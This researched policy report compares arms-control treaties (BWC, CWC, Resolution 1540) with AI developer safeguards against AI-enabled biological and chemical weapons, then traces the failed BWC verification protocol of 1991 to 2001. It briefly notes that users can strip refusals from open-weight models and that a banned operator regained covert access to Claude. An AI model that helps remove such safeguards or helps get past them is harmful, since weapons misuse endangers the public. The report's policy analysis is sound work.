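# Treaties and developer safeguards as ways to curb AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction

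## Two routes against AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction

Weapons of mass destruction are nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. States have built nearly all of them, partly because the work requires specialists, who are scarce. AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude now give anyone with an internet connection a lot of specialist knowledge. Most of it is useful or harmless, but some is relevant to weapons. Governments, scientists and AI companies disagree about how to keep that knowledge from people who would use it to kill.

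The older route is the treaty route, which consists of states' obligations under the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, along with the national laws that implement them. The newer route is developer safeguards. Companies that build AI models test them for dangerous abilities, train them to refuse certain requests and watch for misuse. China's government argues mainly for strengthening the treaty route, while Western governments have relied mostly on the companies.

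### From intent to a usable weapon

Making and using a biological or chemical weapon involves four kinds of work. Planning means choosing what to make and finding out what that requires. Acquiring means getting the starting material and equipment, some of which governments license or restrict. Producing means making enough of the agent, in a form that still works. Delivering means getting it to the intended victims. People who fail at a late stage often have to go back to an early one, because a plan that looks right may not work in the laboratory.

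Few people have carried out a biological attack. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Facilitating Access to Biological Threats*, from the Center for Security Policy Studies at George Mason University, draws on the Global Terrorism Database, which lists 209,706 attacks over fifty years. Only 36 of them, about one in 5,800, involved a biological weapon. The paper stresses how hard it is to obtain, produce and deliver an agent. That difficulty probably explains much of the rarity, but the count does not separate groups that tried and failed from the far larger number that never wanted such a weapon.

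An AI model provides information, so it helps most with planning. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the research by a large international group of experts, general-purpose models let a novice find and understand relevant material faster than with internet searches alone. A model helps less with acquiring, because it can give advice but cannot supply regulated materials or equipment. Delivering is also physical work, which a model can at most help to plan.

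Experts disagree most about production. The biosecurity researcher Lalitha Sundaram, in *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats*, calls the step into the physical world "a significant pinch point". Designs need repeated testing, and laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice rather than reading. On this view, even correct instructions from a chatbot leave a novice a long way from a weapon.

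Models have begun to lower this barrier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, and models can now advise a user in real time over video. The user still has to make the experiment work, but automation may take over some of the handwork too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an association of leading AI companies, describes how AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, could plan experiments, interpret the results and adjust the next round. Cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, would further reduce the need for hands-on skill. The Forum expects this "in the near future".

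Forecasts about AI-enabled weapons go out of date quickly. In March 2025 the US National Academies judged that AI tools could not yet design new viruses, and that they did not necessarily make it easier to turn a computer design into a physical product in the laboratory. Within a year, researchers had used a biological AI model to generate a heavily modified virus, though it infects bacteria, not people. The judgment about laboratory work has held up better, and some experts still regard equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures as serious obstacles for novices.

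Concern has still grown. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an international expert consensus that improving models are lowering the expertise a person needs for biological misuse. It is unclear whether models will mostly make novices competent or save time for people who already have the training. This matters for policy because there are fewer trained people, but they are already much closer to being able to make a weapon.

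### Dual-use

Nearly all the knowledge and equipment in question is dual-use, meaning that it has both peaceful and hostile uses. For example, a brewery, a vaccine manufacturer and a weapons programme could all use similar steel fermentation tanks, so no one can tell from the tank alone what it is for.

The use of software also reveals little about intent. Nathan Paxton, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026), calls biological tools a near-ideal example of dual-use technology because using them reveals almost nothing about what the user intends. Sometimes the users do not know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report by the company that develops Claude, cites the Soviet programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed that they were doing basic or defensive science.

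Dual-use items complicate both routes. A treaty that banned them all would shut down medicine and much of industry, so the conventions ban certain purposes instead, and someone has to establish what an item is for. An AI company has to guess a user's purpose from a conversation. Guessing strictly turns away vaccine researchers, but giving users the benefit of the doubt helps a patient adversary with a plausible cover story.

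### Why biological weapons come first and nuclear weapons last

Knowledge can speed up the development of chemical and biological weapons much more than nuclear and radiological ones, which are held back by access to materials. A nuclear bomb, for example, needs fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium), which advice cannot replace. Anthropic gave this reason for limiting the weapons analysis in its Claude Opus 4.6 risk report to chemical and biological weapons. Policy papers often group all four threats under the abbreviation CBRN, but this grouping is misleading for AI.

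OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds that much of the expertise behind a working nuclear weapon is classified, so a company cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting. OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework lists nuclear and radiological risk as a subject for research, not as one of the categories the company tracks for every major model. Nuclear weapons also have their own treaty and their own inspectors, from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

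Some nuclear risk remains, but it mostly concerns security at nuclear power stations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), written after workshops with nuclear security experts in 2025, names the most severe outcomes as theft of material that could go into a bomb and sabotage that releases radiation. A model might help by piecing together public information about a site. The Forum suggests that stronger physical and computer security at the sites may do more good than focusing on what the models can do.

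Of the other two, biological weapons take priority over chemical ones. Unlike chemicals, some pathogens spread from person to person, so a small release can grow into an epidemic. Anthropic thinks chemical attackers would have to mount many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, which would give the authorities chances to notice. OpenAI also puts biological tests first because biological attacks could be more severe.

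That ordering is reasonable, but it has left chemical risks less studied, even though one of the first warnings about AI and weapons concerned chemistry. Researchers took a tool for making drug candidates less toxic and, with trivial changes, made it search for more toxic ones. Sundaram notes doubts about how much this would help anyone in practice, because many toxic substances are already known and the tool did not address whether the substances it suggested would be stable.

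### What each route controls

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans developing, producing, acquiring and stockpiling biological and toxin weapons. It was the first multilateral disarmament treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). It now has 190 member states, according to *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The treaty has no system for verifying that members comply. UN Secretary-General António Guterres complained about this again on 7 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

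The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and, unlike the BWC, has a system for checking compliance. Members declare their relevant stocks and plants, which inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit. Both conventions define a weapon by the purpose of the agent or chemical. Sundaram therefore concludes that a weapon falls under the ban whether or not its makers used an AI model.

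Weapons conventions bind governments but not terrorist groups, so the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1540* in 2004. It requires every state to deny support to non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to enforce laws against them and to control the relevant materials at home. Because the Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace, it also binds states that never joined the conventions. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540 At a Glance* likens the approach to a 2001 resolution that required all countries to pass counter-terrorism laws.

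Developer safeguards start with the model, which a company tests before release. If the tests suggest that the model could help someone build a weapon, the company adds protections. These include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, classifiers (separate models that read requests or answers and block dangerous ones), checks on who holds an account, and security against theft of the model. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each released models with stronger protections because they could not rule out danger, although neither had definitive evidence of it.

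| | Treaty route | Developer safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | States, and through national law the people, laboratories and firms on their territory | The company, and its users through the terms of service |
| What it controls | Weapons programmes, materials, laboratories, exports | What a model answers, who may use it, who can copy it |
| Who checks | OPCW inspectors for chemical weapons; no international body for biological weapons; national authorities for domestic law | Mostly the company, with some outside testers |
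| What follows a breach | Consultation or a complaint to the Security Council; prosecution of individuals | A blocked answer, a closed account, a report to the authorities |

Both routes are weak on enforcement. A BWC member that suspects another of a breach can consult it or ask the Security Council to investigate (United Nations, 2025), but any of the Council's five permanent members, which include China and the United States, can veto an inquiry. A company can act in seconds, but only against an account. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave life scientists in unsupported regions covert access to Claude, and informed government authorities, but the operator regained access within days.

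OpenAI also promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, but the company itself decides what level is acceptable. Such promises are no longer entirely voluntary, because law has begun to back them. In announcing the framework, OpenAI (2026) tied it to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and to the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act.

The two routes also reach different stages of a weapons effort. Safeguards work when someone asks a model for help, mostly during planning and while solving production problems. The company sees the request but not the laboratory. Treaty obligations apply to physical things. SIPRI (2026) lists oversight of laboratories and production, export controls on dual-use items, and reporting among the key functions of the BWC regime. A laboratory inspector would not ordinarily learn what the staff asked a chatbot.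 DNA synthesis screening, in which firms that make DNA to order check the orders and the customers, covers the acquisition stage, but neither the AI companies nor the conventions run it.

Neither route does much to stop a person who works in a country with poor controls and uses a model without safeguards, though the work itself is still difficult. Specialised biological software is a large part of this gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards.

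### A difference of emphasis

China and the West differ in emphasis, but both use both routes. China, the United States, Britain and the members of the European Union all belong to both conventions. At the UN General Assembly in 2025, according to SIPRI, the United States invited other countries to join an American-led initiative that would use AI to help verify compliance with the BWC. Chinese developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. Chinese and Western scientists have met in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* cites among the efforts to draw "red lines" around abilities such as helping to produce weapons.

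China and Western governments disagree about who should have the main responsibility. Beijing would give more of it to states, through stronger conventions and codes of conduct for scientists. Western governments have mostly asked companies to find and block the dangers in their own products. That approach depends on the company keeping control of its model, but many leading Chinese developers and some Western ones publish theirs for anyone to download and alter. Users can then remove the model's refusals, though their obligations under national law stay the same.

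## How the weapons treaties and Resolution 1540 bind states, and through them AI developers

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bind states, which must then control the people and firms on their territory. Neither convention mentions AI or places duties on companies, so they affect AI developers through national criminal law and export controls. The treaties' wording still matters because it sets minimum requirements for those laws, and the BWC, the CWC and Resolution 1540 differ on when helping someone towards a weapon counts as a breach.

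### The articles of the Biological Weapons Convention

Under Article I, members agree never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins if the kind or the amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The article also covers equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. Under this wording, known as the general-purpose criterion, a germ counts as a weapon because of its intended use, whether or not it is on a list. A government laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but growing far more than any test could need would breach the ban.

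Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention applies to agents whatever their origin or method of production, so it covers a pathogen designed on a computer. *The INTENT Framework*, by Bijl, Cürük and Ding, therefore calls the definition future-proof and says it covers both AI-designed pathogens and the risks from language models. This is right about the pathogens, but a language model is neither a biological agent nor equipment designed to deliver one, so Article I covers what the user makes and probably not the model's advice. In UNODA's *The Biological Weapons Convention at 50* (2025), the international relations scholar Mely Caballero-Anthony argues that the treaty does not fully address synthetic biology or dual-use research, and could become ineffective without specific guidelines. Both positions can be true, because a ban can cover every possible biological weapon and still give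 a laboratory director or an AI company little idea of what to do.

Article III of the BWC bars members from transferring agents, toxins, weapons or equipment to "any recipient whatsoever". UNODA's summary says members also may not assist "anyone" to make or acquire biological weapons, but the treaty's own text on assistance names only states, groups of states and international organisations. Read literally, Article III bans giving a private person a vial of a biological agent but might not ban giving that person instructions. In 2011, the Seventh Review Conference reaffirmed that the article covers recipients at the international, national and sub-national levels, and called for effective national export controls. Such statements guide how the treaty is interpreted but don't amend it, and this one covers transfers more clearly than advice.

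Article IV applies to private companies indirectly, by requiring each member to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory and anywhere else under its control. It leaves the choice of measures open and doesn't mention criminal penalties. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) traces oversight of laboratories and production to Articles I and IV, and export controls to Article III. Resolution 1540 reinforces the export controls, and the Australia Group, an informal association of exporting countries, supplies common control lists.

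Article V provides for members to consult each other, directly or at a meeting. Article VI covers complaints to the Security Council and obliges all members to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. Cuba used Article V after accusing the United States in 1996 of dropping a crop pest, *Thrips palmi*, from an aircraft. The meeting reached no firm finding, and Bijl and colleagues note that Denmark and the Netherlands denied that the convention covered insects. Russia used both articles in 2022, alleging that the United States was backing a biological weapons programme in Ukraine. Other governments rejected the charge as disinformation. When Russia asked the Council for an inquiry, only China voted with it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The convention had no inspectors who could have settled either case.

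Article X gives members a right to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. This right has long been in tension with Article III. Developing countries want their own biotechnology industries, while many advanced countries, according to *Technology Transfers Relevant to the BTWC* (2020), cite Article III to justify technology controls. China sides with the developing countries. In *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from its State Council Information Office, it accuses "a handful of countries" of restricting peaceful science in the name of non-proliferation. An AI company that blocked biology questions from whole countries could expect the same complaint.

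### How the Chemical Weapons Convention checks its members

The CWC also has a general-purpose criterion, under which a toxic chemical or precursor counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and held in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. Chlorine, for example, is on none of the treaty's lists, and water companies use it by the tonne, but it counts as a chemical weapon if it is dropped on a town.

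Inspectors cannot establish the purpose of every chemical in a country, so the treaty adds lists, called schedules, that determine what members must declare.

| Group | What it contains | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Known weapons agents such as sarin and VX, and close precursors, with little or no peaceful use | Hold no more than one tonne in total, for a few permitted purposes, and declare the facilities that make it |
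| Schedule 2 | Toxic chemicals and precursors with limited commercial use | Declare plants above a threshold that depends on the chemical |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene | Declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year |
| Other organic chemicals | Most unscheduled products of the organic chemical industry | Declare plants above a tonnage threshold |

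Each member designates a national authority, usually a government office, which gathers figures from companies and sends declarations to the OPCW every year. The OPCW chooses plants to visit, and its inspectors compare each plant with its declaration and look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. In the years before the Covid-19 pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industrial inspections a year, while several thousand plants were open to inspection.

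China had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. China's State Council Information Office reports that no other member has declared more industrial facilities or received more inspections. Many of the other 193 inspections probably concerned chemical weapons that Japanese troops abandoned in China during the Second World War, which the convention obliges Japan to destroy. China already lets foreign inspectors into its chemical plants, which makes Beijing's preference for treaties somewhat more credible.

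Routine inspections start from a state's own declarations, which can be incomplete. Syria joined the CWC in 2013. In August 2026, OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Bashar al-Assad's government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). By then Assad had fallen and the new authorities were cooperating.

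Under the treaty, any member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection of any site in the other's territory, declared or not. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote within twelve hours to stop it. The inspected state may shield unrelated secrets but cannot refuse the visit. No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first quarter-century. An accusation hurts the accuser if the inspectors find nothing, and the accused can respond with a challenge of its own.

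The CWC's rule on assistance is broader than the BWC's. Members may not assist, encourage or induce "anyone", in any way, to do what the treaty forbids. Article VII also requires each member to pass criminal laws that apply to people and companies on its territory and to its nationals abroad. These laws are most of what the CWC can use against a lone user of an AI model, because inspectors at declared plants have no reason to check chatbot histories, and a person working in a garage makes too little to appear in a declaration.

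Courts may not apply that law as broadly as the treaty defines a weapon. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on a rival's car, mailbox and door knob. Prosecutors had charged her under the American statute that implements the CWC, but the Court found no clear sign that Congress had meant the statute to cover ordinary local assaults.

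### The drug-design experiment and the limits of lists

Fabio Urbina and colleagues changed their drug-design software to reward predicted toxicity instead of penalising it, for a conference held by Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats. They reported the results in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). In under six hours, the software generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included the nerve agent VX and several other known agents, none of which were in the training data. Many of the others were new, and the software predicted that some of these would be more toxic than any publicly known chemical weapon.

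Under the general-purpose criterion, a new molecule made to poison people is a chemical weapon even if no schedule lists it. But customs officers, suppliers and plant managers work largely from lists, and members have been slow to update the schedules even for agents that governments knew about. They added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 in 2019, more than a year after an attacker used one in Salisbury, England.

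The researchers synthesised nothing, and predictions of toxicity can be wrong. Making one of the new molecules would also require ingredients, some of which might be on a control list even if the product was not. So the experiment is better evidence against relying on lists of finished agents than against control lists in general. The work was lawful because its purpose was protective and a file of molecular structures is not a toxic chemical. The same work done with a hostile purpose could arguably count as developing a weapon.

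### What the OPCW has done about AI

The OPCW has a Scientific Advisory Board of 25 independent experts, and its director-general can set up temporary working groups on particular questions. In October 2024, the OPCW and the Moroccan government held a conference on AI in Rabat. The same month, officials from five disarmament bodies discussed new technologies at an event alongside the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. Widely available language models might make it easier for terrorists or rogue states to find instructions for making weapons, according to C4ISRNET's *Leaders wrestle with a potent mix* (2024). Hong Li of the OPCW warned that such models could let malicious people create chemical weapons on their own. The OPCW had formed a temporary working group on AI in response, according to GovConExec's *Disarmament Organizations List Benefits, Concerns Over Access to AI, Other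 Emerging Technologies*.

China hosted an international workshop with the OPCW on AI and the safe and secure management of chemicals, and its 2025 white paper lists AI among the growing concerns around dual-use chemicals. All of these activities are study, advice and training. The OPCW has no authority to test a commercial model or to tell its developer what to block, and the CWC's declaration forms do not cover software.

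### Resolution 1540

The conventions were written for governments, and only the CWC explicitly requires them to punish private people for violations. The Security Council filled much of that gap in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which binds every state.

The resolution imposes three main obligations, according to a Chatham House legal briefing. Paragraph 1 forbids states from giving any support to non-state actors that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Paragraph 2 requires each state to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" against private individuals who make, acquire, possess, develop, transport, transfer or use these weapons. Those laws must also cover attempts, accomplices, assistance and financing. Paragraph 3 requires states to account for and physically secure sensitive items, guard their borders, and control exports, including related brokering, funding and transport.

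In Resolution 1540, the UN Security Council defined a non-state actor as any individual or entity not acting under the lawful authority of a state. That definition covers private AI companies as well as terrorist groups, so paragraph 2 obliges states to have laws that would apply to a company that assisted a weapons effort. Paragraph 8 calls on states to inform industry of its duties under such laws. Paragraph 5 rules out any reading of the resolution that would alter members' rights and obligations under the conventions.

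The controls in paragraph 3 apply to weapons and to "related materials", which are materials, equipment and technology that could be used to design, develop, produce or use the weapons or their means of delivery. A relevant treaty or multilateral arrangement must also cover the item, or a national control list must include it. This second condition matters a great deal for AI, because something can be useful for making a weapon and still fall outside the definition if no treaty, arrangement or list covers it.

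A committee of all fifteen Security Council members monitors how states carry out the resolution. It collects reports, publishes guidance and passes on requests for help. It cannot inspect a country or impose a penalty. In one recent reporting period, the committee and its experts visited four states, all by invitation. In 2022 the Council voted unanimously to extend the committee's mandate to 30 November 2032 and ordered a comprehensive review before December 2027, according to UN Press' *Security Council Extends Mandate of Committee Monitoring Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Weapons* (2022). The renewal also calls on states to "take into account" advances in science and technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Extends 1540 Committee*.

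Under Resolution 1540, states had six months from April 2004 to send a first report. More than twenty years later, 185 have done so and eight have not. The 1540 Committee counts 539 national reports, but in one recent year only two states added anything to theirs. Requests for assistance are also few, with UN Press' *9973rd Meeting (AM)* recording 33 from 24 states.

A report shows what a government has told the committee, which can differ greatly from what its customs officers do. Only six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have enacted export control laws, according to UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), even though the resolution requires all states to have such controls. At a forum in Manila in March 2026, officials from Japan and the Philippines argued that control lists and licensing procedures were no longer an adequate measure of success. They named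 AI among the technologies that complicate enforcement, because knowledge can cross a border without any goods being shipped.

The committee is also short of staff and divided about what its experts may do. In March 2026 it had no chair, and only six of its nine expert posts were filled, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). Any member can block a proposal from the experts by objecting. The United States wants to give the experts more freedom, while Russia wants them under the committee's strict direction. American diplomats complained in November 2025 that one member's opposition had kept the experts away from regional meetings.

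Early work on new technology includes the committee's first voluntary guide to export controls and a project on AI and Resolution 1540, which British universities and officials launched with the UN in September 2025 (UNODA, *1540 TechHorizon Launched*, 2025). Neither the guide nor the project creates a duty for AI developers. The 2027 review would be a natural place to discuss such a duty, and some lawyers already want the resolution to name AI.

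### Whether an answer or a set of weights counts

Two legal words decide how far the existing rules reach an AI model: "assistance" and "technology".

The case for treating a model's answer as assistance is strongest under the CWC, whose phrase "in any way" makes it hard to exclude advice. A chemist who coached a poisoner by telephone would plainly be assisting, and a company whose software gives the same coaching provides the same help. However, "assist" appears alongside "encourage" and "induce", which suggest deliberate conduct. The UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001) similarly hold a state responsible for aiding another state's wrongful act only if the aiding state knows the circumstances. A company that answers millions of questions a day rarely knows the circumstances behind a particular question. Reading "assist" narrowly, to cover only deliberate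 or knowing help, seems better when the help is accidental, but the case for it weakens once someone at the company has read the conversation.

The Australia Group defines "technology" as specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and includes technical assistance such as instruction and consulting. A model's detailed answer about a listed agent could meet this definition. Smith and colleagues report that transfers of controlled software and technology are a growing part of what biological export controls cover, so exporters and licensing officers are used to controlling information that can be sent by email.

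The Australia Group exempts public-domain information and basic scientific research from its export controls, so developers can argue that a model only repeats what is in textbooks and papers. This defence works well for general explanations. It is weaker for troubleshooting, where the model works out why one person's procedure failed, because that answer may not be published anywhere even if every fact in it is public.

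Model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model, are harder to fit into the resolution's definition of "related materials". They arguably belong there, since anyone who has them can get help with design and production at any time. But the weights of a general chatbot are hardly "specific information necessary" for a weapon, and publishing them may bring them under the public-domain exemption. A model trained specifically to design toxins would be a stronger candidate. Governments can settle the question for themselves by putting weights on a national control list. The United States did so in January 2025 for the most powerful closed models, but announced in May that it would rescind the rule. Weights that no list or arrangement covers are probably outside the resolution's definition, however capable the model is.

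### One case under all three instruments

Suppose a private person uses a company's chatbot to solve a production problem and then makes a toxin to kill people. Both conventions cover toxins, so the BWC, the CWC and Resolution 1540 all apply. The user has not breached a treaty, because treaties bind states, but has committed a serious crime in any country with adequate laws. The state has not made a weapon, because under the International Law Commission's articles a private person's acts count as the state's only in special circumstances, such as when the state directed them.

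If the company did not know, it has probably committed no weapons crime. The main American statute on biological weapons, for example, punishes people who act "knowingly". Victims might still sue for negligence. The case is harder if the company's own tests had shown before release that the model could give this kind of help. Criminal law usually distinguishes between knowing that some user might misuse a product and knowing that a particular user will.

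The state's position is also uncertain, because the BWC requires it to prevent weapons as well as prohibit them. In a 2007 judgment on the genocide at Srebrenica, the International Court of Justice held that a duty to prevent requires a state to use all means reasonably available to it, but not to succeed. By analogy, a government with weapons laws and some oversight of AI would meet its duty, while one that had read the company's alarming test results and done nothing would find it harder to show that it had. No court or treaty body has ruled on whether the BWC's "any necessary measures" now include safeguards on AI models.

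If an employee reads the conversation, understands the plan and leaves the account open, the employee or the company may be an accomplice. American law also makes it a crime to give people information on making a weapon of mass destruction while knowing that they intend to use the information for a federal crime of violence. The state meets its obligations by investigating and prosecuting. If officials also knew and let the help continue, the state could be breaching its duty to enforce its laws or, if its conduct amounted to support, paragraph 1 of Resolution 1540.

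If the state had no law against private weapons-making, it was already in breach before the user typed anything. Article VII of the CWC and paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 both require legislation whether or not anything goes wrong, and Article IV of the BWC very likely does too. The company might escape all punishment at home, since there would be no statute to convict it under. The state would probably face only mild consequences. The 1540 Committee could write letters and arrange legal assistance. OPCW members can suspend a country's voting rights, as they did to Syria in 2021, but that was for using chemical weapons and failing to declare them, which is much worse than lacking a statute.

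Most countries where AI companies operate fall between these extremes. They have laws against the weapons, but those laws don't specify how a developer must test a model or which answers it must withhold. The user and the company may also be in different countries. Each government would then police only the party in its own territory, and the country where people died would depend on the other for the chat records. If it suspected the other government of hiding something, it could complain to the Security Council. It could also demand a challenge inspection for a chemical weapon, but no standing inspectorate exists for a purely biological one.

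## The failed verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, 1991 to 2001

Between 1995 and 2001, about 55 governments negotiated a binding protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have required declarations from member states, provided for inspectors and created a procedure for investigating suspected violations. They had a complete text by spring 2001. The United States rejected it that July, and talks on verification have made little progress since.

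### Why the ban had no inspectors

President Richard Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969 and toxin weapons in 1970, and backed a British proposal for an international ban. His government saw little military value in germ weapons, so it was willing to sign a ban that it could not check. The Soviet Union opposed international inspection. Britain's early draft would have let the UN investigate alleged use, but the final treaty only let states complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) points out that the United States had the only acknowledged stockpile to inspect, and had already announced that it would destroy it.

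The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme, partly through the nominally civilian organisation Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a leak but could not make the Soviet Union admit inspectors, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. President Boris Yeltsin did not admit until 1992 that the military was responsible.

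Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, did more than the treaty to expose the programme when he defected to Britain in 1989 and described it to British intelligence. British and American specialists visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts evaded questions and restricted access, but the visitors left convinced that the work was offensive.

Both supporters and opponents of a verification protocol could use this history. International investigators in Sverdlovsk in 1979 could have interviewed doctors and mapped the cases, which is roughly how American scientists later traced the outbreak to the laboratory. But the visitors of 1991 had a defector's account to guide them, and a government running a secret programme was unlikely to declare it. In 2001, Barbara Rosenberg's *US Policy and the BWC Protocol* still listed the former Soviet weapons sites at Kirov, Sverdlovsk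 and Zagorsk among the serious unresolved concerns. Rosenberg chaired the biological weapons working group of the Federation of American Scientists, which supported a protocol.

### From expert study to complete text

At their 1991 review conference, BWC members asked government experts to study whether verification was technically possible. The group, known as VEREX, examined 21 measures, from satellite surveillance and reading scientific journals to on-site interviews, sampling and continuous monitoring. It reported in 1993 that no single measure would be enough but that combinations could increase confidence in compliance.

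A special conference in September 1994 then created the Ad Hoc Group to draft a binding agreement. Its mandate, which Dando and Whitby (2025) quote, called for measures that were reliable but "as non-intrusive as possible", consistent with effective implementation. According to UNODA (2023), the group's four subjects were definitions, confidence-building measures, compliance, and peaceful cooperation under Article X. Combining them let Western states pursue compliance while developing countries pursued access to technology, but a dispute over trade could then hold up an agreement on inspections.

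The United States proposed an ambitious mandate at that stage, with binding obligations, short-notice on-site measures, and coverage of commercial and academic facilities as well as government ones. President Bill Clinton said in 1996 that the group should finish by 1998. But American officials contributed only 16 of more than 450 working papers, compared with 44 from Britain and 78 from South Africa. Rosenberg blames a deadlock between agencies in Washington, each protecting its own interests.

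The group met 24 times, by SIPRI's count. From 1997 the delegates worked on a "rolling text" that marked disputed wording with square brackets. By 2001 it ran to 343 pages. The chairman, Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, then wrote compromises for the disputed passages and released a "composite text" of about 210 pages on 30 March 2001. *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (Rissanen, 2001) reports that the session that considered it ended in May with applause.

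### What the composite text required

*The Composite Protocol Text* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) goes through the chairman's draft article by article. Under the draft, each state would first declare any offensive programme it had run between 1946 and the date it became bound by the BWC, and any defensive programme from the ten years before the protocol. It would then make annual declarations of its current biodefence work and of the civilian sites most relevant to weapons, including all maximum-containment laboratories and certain vaccine plants. A laboratory at the next level down had to be declared only if it had more than 100 square metres of working space and had done particular work, such as making vaccines or genetically modifying a listed pathogen. The draft exempted small biodefence sites. Rosenberg adds that the draft required little information about plants making medicines other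 than vaccines, and exempted them from visits.

Under the draft protocol, an international secretariat could make up to 120 visits a year. Between 60 and 90 of these would be random "transparency visits", in which up to four inspectors would spend up to two days checking a declared site against its declaration. The host state would get at least two weeks' notice and decide what the inspectors saw, and the inspectors could not take samples. Another 6 to 30 visits would help states that had requested assistance, for example with their declarations.

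A separate procedure dealt with declarations that looked wrong or incomplete. The secretariat or another member could ask for an explanation in writing, hold a meeting and suggest a visit. If the declaring state did not offer a visit, the secretariat's director-general would report to a 51-member Executive Council, which could decide on a clarification visit anyway.

For suspected breaches of the BWC itself, a member could request an investigation in the field or at a particular facility. Media reports alone would not count as evidence. The council's voting rule depended on the accusation:

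| Request | When the investigation would go ahead |
|---|---|
| Alleged use of weapons on the requesting state's territory | Unless three quarters of those voting opposed it |
| Alleged use on another state's territory | Unless a simple majority opposed it |
| Suspicious outbreak on the requesting state's territory | Unless two thirds opposed it |
| Suspicious outbreak on another state's territory | Only if a simple majority approved it |
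| Suspected facility | Only if a simple majority approved it |

Under these rules, an American request to investigate Sverdlovsk would have needed 26 votes if the whole council voted. An investigation would therefore have been much harder to start than a challenge inspection under the CWC, which goes ahead unless the accused state wins a three-quarters majority to stop it. The accused state would also have kept the final say over access, although it would have had to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance.

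The secretariat and the council would belong to a new organisation modelled on the OPCW. Before the text was complete, Pearson (1999) estimated in *The Emerging Protocol* that the organisation would need about 200 staff, including 70 inspectors, and cost $30 million a year, about half the OPCW's budget. A 57-member committee would promote the peaceful cooperation that developing countries wanted.

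### What a cheater could expect

The frequency of visits depends on how many sites states would have declared. Pearson estimated 1,600 to 3,200 worldwide, assuming an average of 10 to 20 in each of 160 member states, while the Federation of American Scientists had estimated 2,500. If every site had the same chance of selection, 60 to 90 random visits a year would give these results:

| Declared sites | Average gap between visits to a site | Chance of at least one visit in ten years |
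|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 18 to 27 years | 32% to 44% |
| 2,500 | 28 to 42 years | 22% to 31% |
| 3,200 | 36 to 53 years | 17% to 25% |

Both estimates predate the composite text. Its exemptions may have reduced the number of sites and so made visits to the remaining sites more frequent.

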